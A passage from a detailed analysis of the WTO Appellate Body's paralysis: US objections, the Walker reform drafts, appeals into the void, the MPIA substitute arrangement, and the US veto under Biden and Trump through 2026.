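Other governments therefore agreed with some of the American criticisms, particularly those about deadlines, domestic law and unnecessary rulings. But most, including the European Union, China, India and Canada, rejected the wider claim that the judges had systematically exceeded their powers.

The USTR's own conduct made its case easier to dismiss. *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020) called the report "sophomoric" and said that the USTR itself chronically broke WTO rules, for example by imposing sanctions under Section 301. This criticism of American policy is fair, but the judges had still missed their deadlines.

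### The proposals of 2018 and 2019

On 26 November 2018 the European Union, China, India, Canada and eight other members proposed amendments to the rules on appeals. To meet the American complaints, they suggested, for example, telling the judges to decide only the issues necessary to resolve the dispute. In a second paper the European Union, China and India, later joined by Montenegro, asked for a larger and more independent tribunal, with nine full-time judges instead of seven part-time ones. Each judge would serve a single term of six or eight years.

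The second paper addressed criticisms that the United States had not made and again proposed the single term that American officials had refused in 2016. The United States rejected both papers on 12 December 2018.

In early 2019, the African Group and members including Honduras, Thailand, Brazil and Japan submitted six more sets of proposals. The WTO's General Council, in which all members meet between ministerial conferences, asked David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, to look for common ground. According to Van den Bossche, the United States took no active part in the discussions and proposed no wording of its own.

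On 15 October, *Informal Process on Matters Related to the Functioning of the Appellate Body* (Walker, 2019) presented a draft decision whose contents became known as the Walker principles.

| American complaint | Walker's draft | Change from the existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Missed deadlines | Judges must report within 90 days unless the parties agree to more time | Repeats the limit but allows extensions by consent |
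| Judges staying on | No new cases in a judge's last 60 days; a judge may finish a case only if the hearing took place before the term ended | New limits on Rule 15 |
| Review of facts | No fresh review of the facts | Mostly repeats the existing limit |
| Domestic law | Its meaning is a fact, and nobody may appeal it | Settles the point in favour of the United States |
| Advisory opinions | No rulings on issues that neither party raised, or beyond what the dispute requires | Narrows the duty to address every issue |
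| Precedent | Rulings create no precedent; panels consider earlier ones that they find relevant | Drops the "cogent reasons" test |
| Overreach | Judges may not add to or diminish rights, and must apply the special rule for dumping cases | Repeats existing rules |

The WTO would also have automatically started looking for a new judge 180 days before each judge's term ended. Governments would have met the Appellate Body at least once a year to discuss its work, but not pending cases or individual judges.

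Walker had made some of the language firmer since July. The October draft said that judges "may not", rather than "should not", rule on issues the parties had not raised. He told governments that adopting the decision would amount to "a shared assessment" that the Appellate Body had, in some respects, not been working as intended, which was a considerable admission to ask of members that had defended it.

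#### Why the United States refused

The United States rejected the draft at the same meeting. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Trump administration maintained that members first had to address why the Appellate Body felt free to disregard the words of the DSU. If judges had ignored a rule as plain as the 90-day limit, repeating it in a second text would give them no new reason to follow it.

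This argument was strongest against the parts of the draft that mattered most to American industry. *Lights Go Out at the WTO's Appellate Body Despite Concessions Offered* (2019), published by the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, counts the sentence on dumping among the concessions to Washington. But that sentence only required judges to interpret the Anti-Dumping Agreement in accordance with Article 17.6(ii), which they believed they had always done. The draft did not reject their interpretation and would have left the ban on zeroing in place. It also did not mention public bodies.

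The argument was weaker on procedure. The draft answered disputed questions about domestic law, Rule 15 and precedent largely as the United States wished, so it did more than restate broken rules. It was also clear that the judges missed their deadlines because they had too many large appeals and too few staff. The draft included no penalty for breaking the rules, but the United States could have proposed one.

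Better wording would probably not have been enough. In March 2019 Lighthizer told the Senate Finance Committee that the crisis gave the United States "leverage" for wider reform of the WTO, Van den Bossche reports. That would have left other governments unsure what they had to concede to unblock the appointments.

Walker warned in October that the Appellate Body would lose its quorum even if members acted that day, because choosing judges took too long. A draft of 28 November contained much the same concessions, and the United States again refused. Roberto Azevêdo, the WTO's Director-General, then promised intensive consultations on a permanent solution, according to EUROMETAL's *DG Azevêdo to launch intensive consultations on resolving Appellate Body impasse*.

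### Whether the members could have voted

The United States had one vote among 164 and no formal veto in most WTO bodies. Article IX of the agreement that created the WTO allows members to vote when they cannot reach consensus, normally by a majority of the votes cast. Some lawyers therefore suggested filling the seats by vote over the American objection.

The Dispute Settlement Body could not appoint Appellate Body members by vote, because it may decide only by consensus. The General Council has the same membership and may vote, but the DSU gives the power of appointment to the Dispute Settlement Body. Under Article IV of the WTO agreement, the General Council convenes as the Dispute Settlement Body when it carries out that body's duties, and Van den Bossche thinks that the consensus rule would then apply again.

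He sees a better route through the Ministerial Conference, the WTO's highest body, which can decide all matters by majority. Supporters of a vote could also have argued that Article 17.2 of the DSU requires members to fill vacancies as they arise, so one government should not be able to block appointments indefinitely. *Breaking the Impasse of Appointing Members of the WTO Appellate Body* favours a majority vote in the General Council, though it accepts that this would not solve every problem. The opposing argument is that governments wrote a special rule for appointments, which a general voting rule should not override, but neither side could point to a text that settled the question.

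A majority would probably not have been hard to find. In 2020 and 2021 at least 120 members repeatedly sponsored a proposal to begin appointing judges. But the General Council had decided only a handful of matters by vote since 1995, none of them about disputes. Van den Bossche thought a vote on anything important was highly unlikely, especially against strong American opposition.

Other governments had their own reasons to avoid a vote. Deciding by consensus protected each of them from being outvoted later on something it cared about. A vote would also have left the American complaints unanswered, which is partly why Payosova and colleagues rejected such procedural workarounds. The new judges would have had to decide cases against a government that denied they had been legally appointed. The United States already disputed the validity of reports that were late or signed by judges whose terms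 had ended, and it would very likely have disputed the new judges' rulings too.

Countries can choose international judges without giving any one country a veto. Candidates for the International Court of Justice need a majority in both the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, and no permanent member of the Security Council can block them alone. The WTO's founders gave every member government a veto over appointments to the Appellate Body. In 1994 Strom Thurmond warned the Senate that small countries would outvote the United States at the WTO. Those countries had a strong reason to try in 2019, when the United States was blocking all appointments, but they let the Appellate Body close instead.

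## Disputes without an appeals body, since December 2019

After the Appellate Body closed, a government could still demand WTO consultations, get a panel over the other side's objection and receive the panel's report. But the loser could now stop the report from becoming binding by lodging an appeal that nobody could hear, which trade lawyers call an "appeal into the void".

### How an appeal into the void works

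If a panel finds that a country's import tariff breaks WTO rules, the losing government can appeal before the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB) adopts the report. Under the Dispute Settlement Understanding (DSU), the DSB cannot adopt the report until the appeal is finished, and the appeal never finishes because the Appellate Body has no judges. The loser therefore has no legal duty to remove the tariff, the period for compliance never starts, and the winner cannot ask for permission to retaliate.

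The old GATT veto was broader because it also covered the creation of panels, but it was more awkward to use because a government had to refuse consensus openly. An appeal requires only one notice, which the DSU entitles every losing party to file. The European Union told WTO members in February 2026 that appeal was a right, but that using it now "amounts to effectively blocking this dispute" (EEAS, *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026*, 2026).

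The lack of an appeals body helps only accused governments. Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, points out that an accused government that wins before the panel has no reason to appeal, while a complainant that loses gains nothing by appealing to a tribunal that cannot reverse the panel. Pahis counted 18 appeals into the void against panel reports issued from 2020 to 2022, and accused governments filed 17 of them. China filed the other as a complainant, after failing to overturn American safeguard tariffs on solar products.

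### Who has used it

The United States filed the most appeals in those three years, but eight other members filed at least one.

| Appealing government | Appeals, reports of 2020–22 | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | China (3), Canada, South Korea, Norway, Switzerland, Turkey |
| India | 3 | Australia, Brazil, Guatemala |
| China | 1 | United States |
| European Union | 1 | Russia |
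| Indonesia | 1 | European Union |
| Morocco | 1 | Tunisia |
| Pakistan | 1 | United Arab Emirates |
| Saudi Arabia | 1 | Qatar |
| South Korea | 1 | Japan |

Panels issued 25 reports in this period, and in 22 of those cases the parties had no standing agreement to arbitrate appeals. In 18 of the 22, or about 82%, one party appealed "into the void", to an Appellate Body that could not hear the case. That rate alone does not prove bad faith, since governments had appealed about 90% of panel reports in the Appellate Body's later years. But where the two sides had agreed to binding arbitration, the losing respondent appealed in only two of five cases. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that some governments would have accepted their defeats if a working appeals body had existed.

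By April 2025 the WTO was reporting 32 rulings appealed into the void. That total may include the ten appeals left undecided when the appeals body closed, so it does not necessarily mean 14 new appeals since 2022. Two later appeals, by the European Union and the United States, bring the total to at least 34.

The European appeal is the more surprising of the two because the European Union has done the most to promote a substitute for the Appellate Body. In October 2025 a panel ruled against EU duties on Indonesian stainless steel. One issue was whether the EU could treat Chinese money for producers in Indonesia as a subsidy under WTO rules. The EU appealed on 21 November and said it would explain its case further "when an appeal instance becomes available". Indonesia filed its own appeal six days later and complained that the EU had not offered arbitration. The EU replied that it had repeatedly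 offered arbitration, that Indonesia had refused, and that Indonesia had blocked an earlier ruling on raw materials by appealing it.

### The Inflation Reduction Act case

In March 2024 China complained about the Inflation Reduction Act, the climate law President Biden signed in 2022. The law gave tax credits to renewable energy projects and a bonus to those that used American steel and enough American-made components. WTO rules prohibit subsidies that depend on the use of domestic goods.

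According to Naidu's *Into the Void* (2026), an analysis for the South Centre, the United States did not dispute that the bonus broke the rules. Its only defence was the GATT's exception for measures that protect public morals. It argued that Americans regarded certain Chinese economic practices as unfair competition and morally wrong.

On 30 January 2026 the panel rejected this defence, for reasons that drew on the law's own design:

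- Officials and senators had promoted the law as a way to secure energy supplies and bring back manufacturing. None of those whose remarks the panel examined had described it in moral terms.
- A project built with foreign steel lost the bonus but still got the basic credit. A government that thought the steel immoral would hardly subsidise its use.
- The steel rule shut out Japan, Canada and the European Union along with China, while the rule on components left room for some Chinese parts.

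ARY News' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies* reported that the panel had recommended that the United States withdraw the bonus by 1 October 2026. The Office of the US Trade Representative said the ruling showed that WTO rules could not deal with excess capacity. The United States appealed on 23 February, so the October deadline lost its legal force. Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026) reported that the next day the United States again blocked members from filling the Appellate Body's seats.

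The Trump administration was defending a law it had spent a year trying to dismantle. Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, an American research group, thought it could have relied on the exceptions for conserving resources or protecting life, but "preferred to play a predictably losing hand". Naidu infers that the quality of a defence matters less when a government can appeal any loss into the void. That is plausible, though those exceptions might not have saved the bonus either, since WTO judges have been reluctant to excuse rules that favour local producers.

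Naidu also argues that the ban on such rules now binds only countries too weak to ignore it. This is too strong as a statement of law, because Morocco and Indonesia blocked rulings the same way the United States did, by filing a notice of appeal. Wealth matters more for the subsidies themselves. Naidu cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate of $825 billion over ten years, which few countries could afford, although it covers all of the law's clean energy tax credits, not just the illegal bonus.

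The ruling attracted little attention in Washington. Politico's trade newsletter listed it 12th of 13 items, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *The World Trade Organization Rules Against Biden’s Clean Energy Law* (2026).

### The substitute appeal system

Article 25 of the DSU allows two governments to settle a dispute by arbitration and leaves the procedure almost entirely to them. In March 2020 ministers from 16 WTO members, including the European Union, China, Brazil and Canada, used it to create the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), as WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA* records. Participants promise, before they know who will win, to take any appeal against one another to arbitrators instead of the Appellate Body. The timing matters because a government that has just lost has little reason to agree.

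Three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear each appeal, serving in rotation as Appellate Body members did. Their award binds both sides without the DSB's approval. They may consider only questions of law, and only those that the parties have raised and that must be decided to resolve the dispute. They should finish within 90 days. Pahis notes that these rules respond to American complaints about the Appellate Body.

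The participants choose the pool of arbitrators by consensus, a feature they kept from the WTO even though it had proved dangerous there. So far nobody has abused it. According to *MPIA Update* (2025), they replaced part of the pool on schedule in June 2025, drawing five names at random, reappointing one of the five and agreeing on four new arbitrators.

Cambodia joined in September 2026, which brought the membership to 62, counting the European Union and its 27 member states separately. The participants account for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). That figure probably includes their trade with non-participants. If so, it overstates the arrangement's reach, because the arrangement does not cover disputes with non-participants, such as one between China and the United States. The list in Global Affairs Canada's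 *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) includes Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom but not the United States, India, Indonesia, South Korea, Morocco or Saudi Arabia. Those six non-participants filed 15 of the 18 appeals in the table.

#### The awards

The arrangement's first award, in December 2022, concerned Colombian anti-dumping duties on frozen fries from Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands. Colombian officials had tested for dumping by comparing export prices with prices in the United Kingdom instead of those in the producers' home countries. The panel ruled that the officials had opened the investigation improperly because nobody had explained why British prices were appropriate. Colombia appealed on 6 October, and the arbitrators delivered a 39-page award in less than 90 days.

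The arbitrators, acting under a system that the United States had declined to join, also gave effect to Article 17.6(ii), the American-backed rule on permissible interpretations that had made little difference in the zeroing disputes.

Compliance was slow even though the appeal was quick. In February 2026, more than three years after the award, the European Union welcomed Colombia's efforts to comply but told the DSB that the matter was still unresolved.

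Turkey did not belong to the arrangement when it lost a case over rules that favoured medicines made in Turkey, but it agreed with the European Union to arbitrate that one appeal. The arbitrators included former Appellate Body members and people from the MPIA's pool, and they finished in July 2022, after exactly 90 days. The MPIA's own second award came out in July 2025, according to the law firm Aceris Law, in a case that the European Union had brought against China over court orders in patent disputes.

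### Settling, waiting and not appealing

Most disputes between governments that had agreed to arbitrate appeals never reached the arbitrators. Costa Rica lost to Mexico over restrictions on avocados and did not appeal. The European Union and Turkey agreed to arbitrate any appeal over European steel safeguards, but neither appealed. Australia and Canada settled a dispute over wine. The prospect of a binding appeal may have encouraged these results, since a government that expects to lose an appeal has little reason to file one. But governments that sign such agreements are probably more willing to comply in the first place.

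A few governments have accepted rulings without such an agreement. The United States did not appeal a panel report on its duties on Spanish olives, so the DSB adopted it. After years of litigation over cigarette taxes and customs rules, Thailand and the Philippines brought in a facilitator to help them negotiate.

In other disputes, the two sides ask the DSB to extend the deadline for adopting a report, and the loser holds off appealing while they talk. Members postponed adoption of an April 2023 report on India's tariffs on technology products for the ninth time, until 27 October 2026, according to Raja. China and Turkey have also postponed adoption of a July 2026 report against Turkish restrictions on Chinese electric vehicles, in their case until 17 December. The delay lets the loser keep its measure in force, while the winner keeps a ruling that the loser has not yet blocked by appealing.

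When members do adopt a report, the old procedures still work, though slowly. Indonesia won a case against European rules on palm oil in biofuels and asked for permission to retaliate. In June 2026 the two sides agreed on the order of the remaining steps and allowed for appeal arbitration if they disagreed about compliance, according to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026). In July the European Parliament delayed compliance, as the US Congress had often done after WTO rulings. It objected to the changes that the European Commission had drafted, which would therefore not take effect in September as planned, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026).

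### Fewer new cases

Governments have brought far fewer disputes since the Appellate Body closed. Pahis counts 22 from 2020 to 2022, or about seven a year, against an average of 24 a year over the previous 25 years. That average includes a rush of cases in the WTO's first years, so 2003 to 2017 is a fairer comparison. The table's figures up to 2018 come from the WTO's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), with the averages calculated from the yearly totals. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026).

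| Period | New cases per year |
|---|---|
| 1995–2002 | 35 |
| 2003–2017 | 17 |
| 2018 | 38 |
| 2020–2022 | 7 |
| 2024 | 10 |
| 2025 | 13 |

On this comparison, the number of cases fell by more than half after 2019 and then partly recovered. *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) pointed out that the 2025 figure was the highest since 2019. The recovery may not last, since governments brought only two or three disputes in the first seven months of 2026, judging by the WTO's case numbers.

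Pahis thinks the risk of an appeal into the void was almost certainly one reason for the fall, but not the only one. The pandemic probably contributed in 2020 and 2021. Some governments were still willing to take the risk, since 14 of the 22 new disputes involved at least one member outside the MPIA.

WTO members still ask for panels. In February 2026 China obtained a panel against India's incentives for car and renewable energy manufacturers, and the European Union asked for one against China over patent licensing. In July Russia requested a panel on the European Union's carbon border levy. The European Union objected that a country waging war on Ukraine could not expect the benefits of WTO rules.

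There seems to be no study that measures whether compliance or trade has suffered. Either effect would be hard to isolate. A ruling that has not been adopted sets no deadline for compliance, so a government that ignores it is not counted as failing to comply. A pandemic, a war in Europe and several rounds of American tariffs have also affected trade since 2019, and any effect from the loss of an appeals tribunal would be small by comparison.

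### Whether the system still works

Robert Howse, a law professor at New York University, argued in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* (2023) that the damage was less serious than most trade lawyers believed. He observed that governments were still bringing a steady stream of cases. In the first year they might have hoped that President Biden would soon restore the Appellate Body, but that hope could not explain the later cases.

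Howse had also read all the panel rulings issued since the Appellate Body closed and found that they still followed its decisions. The parties seldom asked panels to depart from them. This disappointed those in Washington who had hoped to be rid of the case law. Howse thought its main principles had become part of an informal constitution for world trade.

The old system did not always secure compliance either. European governments put up with years of retaliation over bananas and hormone-treated beef without changing their rules, and Antigua never found a way to use its right to retaliate against the United States. Nobody took those cases as a sign that the WTO was collapsing. Howse wrote that most trade still took place under the tariffs and customs rules that members had agreed. He called the situation "messy but not catastrophic" and suggested that members might one day create an appeals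 tribunal whose authority the United States could accept case by case, much as it does with the International Court of Justice.

By contrast, Peter Van den Bossche (2023), a former Appellate Body member, describes an "existential crisis" and a "major governance failure" in *Can the WTO Dispute Settlement System Be Revived?* The European Union likewise tells the DSB every month that the WTO no longer guarantees a binding result.

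Howse argues persuasively that panel rulings kept much of their legal authority, and the frozen fries award showed that a substitute tribunal could correct an old mistake without starting again. But his evidence concerns how governments begin cases and how judges reason, and Van den Bossche's worry is how cases end. In the years just before Howse wrote, the loser blocked the result in about four out of five cases where it could. The steady stream of disputes he describes was also less than half the usual number.

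Events since 2023 have weakened his point about ordinary trade as well. In February 2026 the United States imposed a temporary surcharge of 10% on almost all imports, and in July it put new tariffs on dozens of economies.

The growth of the MPIA has made his patience look more reasonable, at least for its participants. *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* suggests that a stopgap that works well enough may become permanent. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to stay closed for years and hope the MPIA will eventually serve every member. They warn that many of the appeal reforms governments have discussed would weaken the MPIA if its participants adopted them.

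### Brazil's case against American tariffs

The United States is outside the arrangement, so a government that challenges its tariffs must expect it to appeal any adverse ruling into the void. Brazil has brought two such challenges. The first, in 2025, was against an earlier round of tariffs, including a 40% duty on its goods. The US Supreme Court then gave Brazil more relief than the WTO could. On 20 February 2026 it ruled that the emergency powers law behind that duty did not authorise tariffs, according to a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (冯, 2026, *巴西诉诸WTO挑战美国301条款，两项措施最高涉37.5%关税税率*).

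The US government turned to Section 301, the law whose use other countries had hoped to restrain when they agreed to binding rulings. On 22 July it put a 25% duty on nearly 3,000 types of Brazilian goods after an investigation into matters such as electronic payments, ethanol and illegal deforestation. Two days later it added a 12.5% duty after a second investigation, which covered 60 economies and concerned imports made with forced labour. Brazil calculated that 16.5% of its exports to the United States faced both duties, a total of 37.5%.

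Brazil asked for consultations within days. It argued that the duties violated the GATT and the DSU, according to Xinhua's *Brazil initiates WTO dispute consultations over additional duties imposed by U.S* (2026). The DSU claim presumably rests on Article 23, in which members promised not to judge violations for themselves. The two governments met on 25 September without result.

On 24 November Brazil requested a panel in DS646. The United States objected, saying that its investigations dealt with longstanding concerns about Brazilian policies that harmed it (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). The United States can block the request only once, so Brazil can get its panel by asking again.

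In the Inflation Reduction Act case, the panel reported 16 months after it was created. At that pace, a panel created in December 2026 would report in about April 2028, and Brazil would get nothing for the duties its exporters had paid by then.

A favourable report would still give Brazil an independent finding to use in negotiations, and other countries subject to the forced-labour tariffs could cite its reasoning. The claim would also survive if members ever revived the Appellate Body, although it would join a long queue.

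Brazil could retaliate without waiting for the WTO, and in July it said it would invoke its own Reciprocity Law. But retaliating without the WTO's permission would breach Article 23, the rule Brazil seems to be accusing the United States of breaking. If the United States then won a panel ruling against Brazil, Brazil could also appeal into the void. That would be embarrassing, because Brazil has asked other members to make a political commitment to "refrain from appealing into the void".

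In the cotton dispute, the WTO authorized Brazil to retaliate, so the United States paid it not to. A panel report on the tariffs can give Brazil similar leverage only if the United States chooses not to appeal.

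## Why the veto outlasted changes of president, 2021–2026

At nearly every regular meeting of the Dispute Settlement Body (DSB), most WTO members propose to start choosing judges for the Appellate Body. President Biden could have ended the American veto at any of these meetings during his term by having his delegate stay silent. His delegates objected throughout his term, and President Trump's have objected since he returned to office in January 2025.

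### Biden's terms

In February 2021, a month after Biden took office, the United States told the DSB that it still had "systemic concerns", which it had been raising for more than 16 years. Hart and Murrill found that the new administration tied any change of position to the outcome of talks on reforming dispute settlement.

Trump's officials had taken little part in talks on fixing the dispute system in 2019, but Biden's helped to lead them and accepted a deadline. In June 2022 trade ministers in Geneva promised to hold discussions aimed at a "fully and well-functioning" system by 2024. In January 2023 María Pagán, the US ambassador to the WTO, was still aiming for the end of 2024, according to Reuters' *U.S. wants WTO dispute system fixed by 2024*.

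The Biden administration did not think a working dispute system needed the old Appellate Body. "The goal here is not restoring the appellate body," Katherine Tai, Biden's US Trade Representative, said in a September 2023 speech covered in AJOT's *Biden's trade chief backs WTO reform agenda*. She argued that dispute settlement was supposed to help governments reach agreed solutions but had become synonymous with litigation, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Wants Reformed WTO Pointed at China, Tai Says*. Robert Lighthizer, her Republican predecessor, had made a similar complaint.

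In July 2023 the United States circulated a paper with ten objectives for a reformed system. The United States wanted disputes to be cheaper, quicker and more open to the public, and it wanted judges to stop changing the rules without every member's consent. The paper made no specific proposals and did not say whether there should be appeals. *No room for trade disputes on national security issues, says US* (Kanth 2023) reports that the Americans had already privately presented a plan for appeals. China, the European Union, Canada, Australia, India, Pakistan and South Africa opposed it at a day-long meeting on 8 June. Negotiators told Kanth that the plan seemed to suggest a body "without any teeth". They spoke anonymously and were mostly critics of the United States, but Pagán later confirmed that appeals were the main point of disagreement.

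### The security rulings of December 2022

One of the ten objectives was to stop WTO judges from ruling on questions of national security. The United States had recently lost on this point. In 2018 Trump imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, saying that imports threatened national security. The GATT's security exception, Article XXI, lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as a war or "other emergency in international relations". The United States argued that these words left the judgment entirely to the government taking the action.

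China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey challenged the tariffs, and on 9 December 2022 WTO panels ruled for all four. The panels decided for themselves whether there was an emergency in international relations, and found that the worldwide glut of steel and aluminium was not serious enough to count as one.

The Biden administration rejected the rulings and said it would not remove the tariffs in response. In January 2023 it appealed the rulings to the Appellate Body, which had no members because of the US veto on appointments, so the rulings could not take effect. Biden had inherited both the tariffs and the veto from Trump.

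In December 2024, shortly before leaving office, the administration proposed that WTO members adopt an official interpretation of the security exception, under which each government would judge its own security measures. Under the proposal, countries harmed by such measures could bring a "non-violation" complaint, an old GATT procedure for a government that has lost expected trade benefits even though nobody has broken a rule. Norway, for example, could have asked for help working out how much trade it might withdraw in return for its lost steel sales, without any panel deciding whether the American tariffs were justified.

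The second Trump administration asked for much the same interpretation in March 2026 (*The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions*, 2026), but did not mention non-violation complaints. Under its version, set out in the United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), a panel would only note that a government had invoked its security interests. It is unclear whether Norway would get anything.

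### Reform talks without an answer on appeals

Marco Molina, Guatemala's deputy ambassador, began coordinating informal talks on dispute settlement in February 2023, according to *TIMELINE: WTO reform talks from 2022* (Trade β Blog, 2026), by the trade analysts Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe. The talks were meant to focus on what each government needed from the system rather than its official position. In July 2023 Molina issued a confidential progress report. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *WTO Dispute Settlement Reform Uncertain* reported that members were divided over how to hold judges accountable and whether to confine rulings to what a dispute required, both of which had long concerned the United States.

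The talks eventually produced a single text with many suggestions for better procedure, but, as TradeExperettes' *Quick Win No. 6* notes, it did not deal with appeals, the part of the system that the United States had closed.

On 21 February 2024, five days before ministers were due to meet in Abu Dhabi, news came out that Guatemala had dismissed Molina, and his talks ended. Tai praised the progress in Abu Dhabi, but the ministers agreed on nothing specific. Usha Dwarka-Canabady, the ambassador of Mauritius, restarted the talks at the end of May. By December members had moved closer on how to help developing countries use the system, though they still disagreed on details.

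WTO members missed the 2024 deadline for dispute reform. Lawder reports in *WTO fails on dispute reforms before Trump takes office, US ambassador says* that Pagán told reporters members remained divided over "what kind of appeal is necessary and appropriate". She thought some governments had simply hoped that Washington would change its mind. Dwarka-Canabady had also left her post as facilitator, so the talks had no leader or deadline when Trump took office a month later.

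### The second Trump administration

Trump's officials repeated the established legal complaint and cast more doubt on whether any reform could satisfy them. They told the DSB in July 2025 that the limits on the judges' powers were vital to American sovereignty because those limits kept the country from becoming subject to "rules that the U.S. Congress has not approved". They added that the United States would reflect on how far a reformed system was possible (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the July 25, 2025, DSB Meeting*, 2025). By April 2026, USTR was saying that talks could not be productive until the other members had reflected on this too.

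In September 2025 the United States gave a more practical reason. It said it had often won cases with little benefit to the industry concerned, because the losing government delayed changes or made unsatisfactory ones. It was therefore looking increasingly to "alternative tools", according to *US blocks Appellate Body appointments, highlighting its sovereignty* (Kanth, 2025). The United States had made a similar complaint about the GATT in the 1980s, and binding rulings were supposed to be the remedy.

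Petter Ølberg, Norway's ambassador, was by then running separate talks on other WTO reforms, covering decision-making, special treatment for developing countries and fair competition. In December 2025 the Trump administration asked in its paper *On WTO Reform* to add three topics: the security exception, the role of the WTO's staff and the most-favoured-nation principle, under which a member must generally offer every other member its best tariff. Its longer paper in March 2026 made suggestions on six subjects, but not on the Appellate Body.

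Ministers spent a day discussing reform at their conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 but made no meaningful progress. They also failed to renew a ban on tariffs on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software. In May Joseph Barloon, the new American ambassador, complained that 164 members had supported a compromise and two had not. He dismissed the proposed programme of work on reform as flawed and said that any future WTO negotiations would be among groups of willing members (Barloon (2026), *WTO General Council Meeting*). By then 130 members had been asking the United States for years to stop blocking appointments to the Appellate Body.

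### The 102nd refusal

Talks on dispute settlement resumed after Brazil's ambassador, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, became chair of the DSB in April 2026. According to *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (Kanth, 2026), he opened them on 23 June, immediately after a meeting at which the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 98th time. In May, the United States had suggested that members discuss a reform that did not simply restore the old body "with all of its fundamental problems".

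Members began by agreeing in September that they needed to relearn the system's history and what earlier talks had covered, according to Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026). An information session on 27 October dealt with alternatives to litigation and with making panel reports final. Another, on 24 November, dealt with poorer countries' access to the system.

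Making panel reports final would end appeals into the void without reviving the Appellate Body. But governments would have no way to correct a panel's mistakes, and the United States could no longer block rulings against it by appealing.

At the October DSB meeting, the United States cautioned the chair against summarising members' views in future reports, because the sessions were informal. Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026) found this objection in the United States' own published statement. The WTO had not published a news story on the meeting, a rare omission since it began the series in 2008.

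At the same meeting the United States listed 56 examples, from 2000 to 2019, of what it considered breaches of the WTO agreements by the Appellate Body. Other governments can at least respond to objections to specific rulings, but the list did not include what the United States would accept in return for appointing judges.

WTO members first proposed filling the Appellate Body vacancies in November 2017, when the proposal had 27 sponsors. The United States blocked it for the 67th time in July 2023, under Biden (Kanth 2023, *African Group seeks transparency & inclusiveness in DS reform talks*), and for the 100th time in September 2026 (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

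On 24 November 2026 Colombia presented the proposal to fill the Appellate Body's vacancies for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 of the WTO's 166 members. According to the WTO, the United States said that the Appellate Body's breaches had become systemic and that nobody had acted on them. It did not accept that the Appellate Body should operate while members discussed reform. Colombia answered that members had a legal duty to fill vacancies as they arose. More than 25 other members supported the proposal, but the vacancies were not filled.

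### Trade remedies

Industries that rely on trade remedies have the oldest grievance, which Congress took up in the Trade Act of 2002. In *WTO 2025* (2022), Alan Wolff, the former deputy USTR who had testified in 1995, described well over a decade of American complaints that the system was undermining trade remedies. Steel producers and steelworkers have allies in both parties, which helps explain why a change of president made so little difference.

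The economists Chad Bown and Soumaya Keynes make this argument more fully in *Why Trump Shot the Sheriffs* (2020). When the United States joined the WTO, it accepted limits on its older ways of dealing with unwelcome imports, such as pressing other countries to restrict their exports. Trade remedies then became more important, and the Appellate Body restricted those as well.

If trade remedies fully explained the veto, the United States should be willing to restore appeals in return for permission to use zeroing and a broader definition of "public body", or for an exemption of trade remedies from appeal. Exporters such as Japan, South Korea and Brazil would resist, but the terms would be clear. The American papers of 2023 and 2026 do not propose such a bargain. One reason may be that the industries protected by trade remedies already have much of what they want, because the United States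 can block any new ruling against the duties that protect them by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

### A legal grievance that nobody can remedy

The United States could also have a sound legal complaint, whichever industries benefit from it. Howse agrees that the judges ignored the special rule on deference in dumping cases, and thinks they did so because they could not reconcile it with the general rules for interpreting treaties.

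The broader charge of overreach has less support among experts. Most of those GAO consulted in 2003 rejected it, but that survey was small and came before most of the zeroing rulings.

A government that objected mainly because nobody could correct the judges should accept a tribunal with tighter limits and a practical way for members to reverse its rulings. The 2019 Walker draft offered tighter limits but no new way to reverse rulings.

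In a March 2026 paper, the United States asked WTO members to adopt an authoritative interpretation of the security exception, which is the nearest thing the WTO has to overruling its judges. It could have asked for similar interpretations on zeroing and public bodies but did not. American officials may expect to lose on those questions, since most members export to the United States and benefit from the existing rulings. If so, they object partly to what most other governments want, and a better way of correcting judges would not remove that objection.

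### China and national security

Kelly Ann Shaw, a White House economic official in Trump's first term, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that the WTO was not designed for a large economy with as much state control as China's. She said the United States had won more than 20 cases against China without solving the problem of excess industrial capacity. She also complained in *Advancing America's Interests at the World Trade Organization's 14th Ministerial Conference* (Shaw 2026) that the Appellate Body had taken away tools the United States used against unfair trade, including from China. Tai made similar complaints about Chinese industrial policy.

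China's rise explains why Republicans and Democrats agree on the WTO more than they once did, but not how the dispute began. Congress complained about the judges in August 2002, eight months after China joined, and most of the zeroing cases were with allies. If China were the main reason for the veto, changes to appeals would not satisfy the United States. It would also want stricter rules on subsidies, or freedom to treat China differently from other members, and China could block either.

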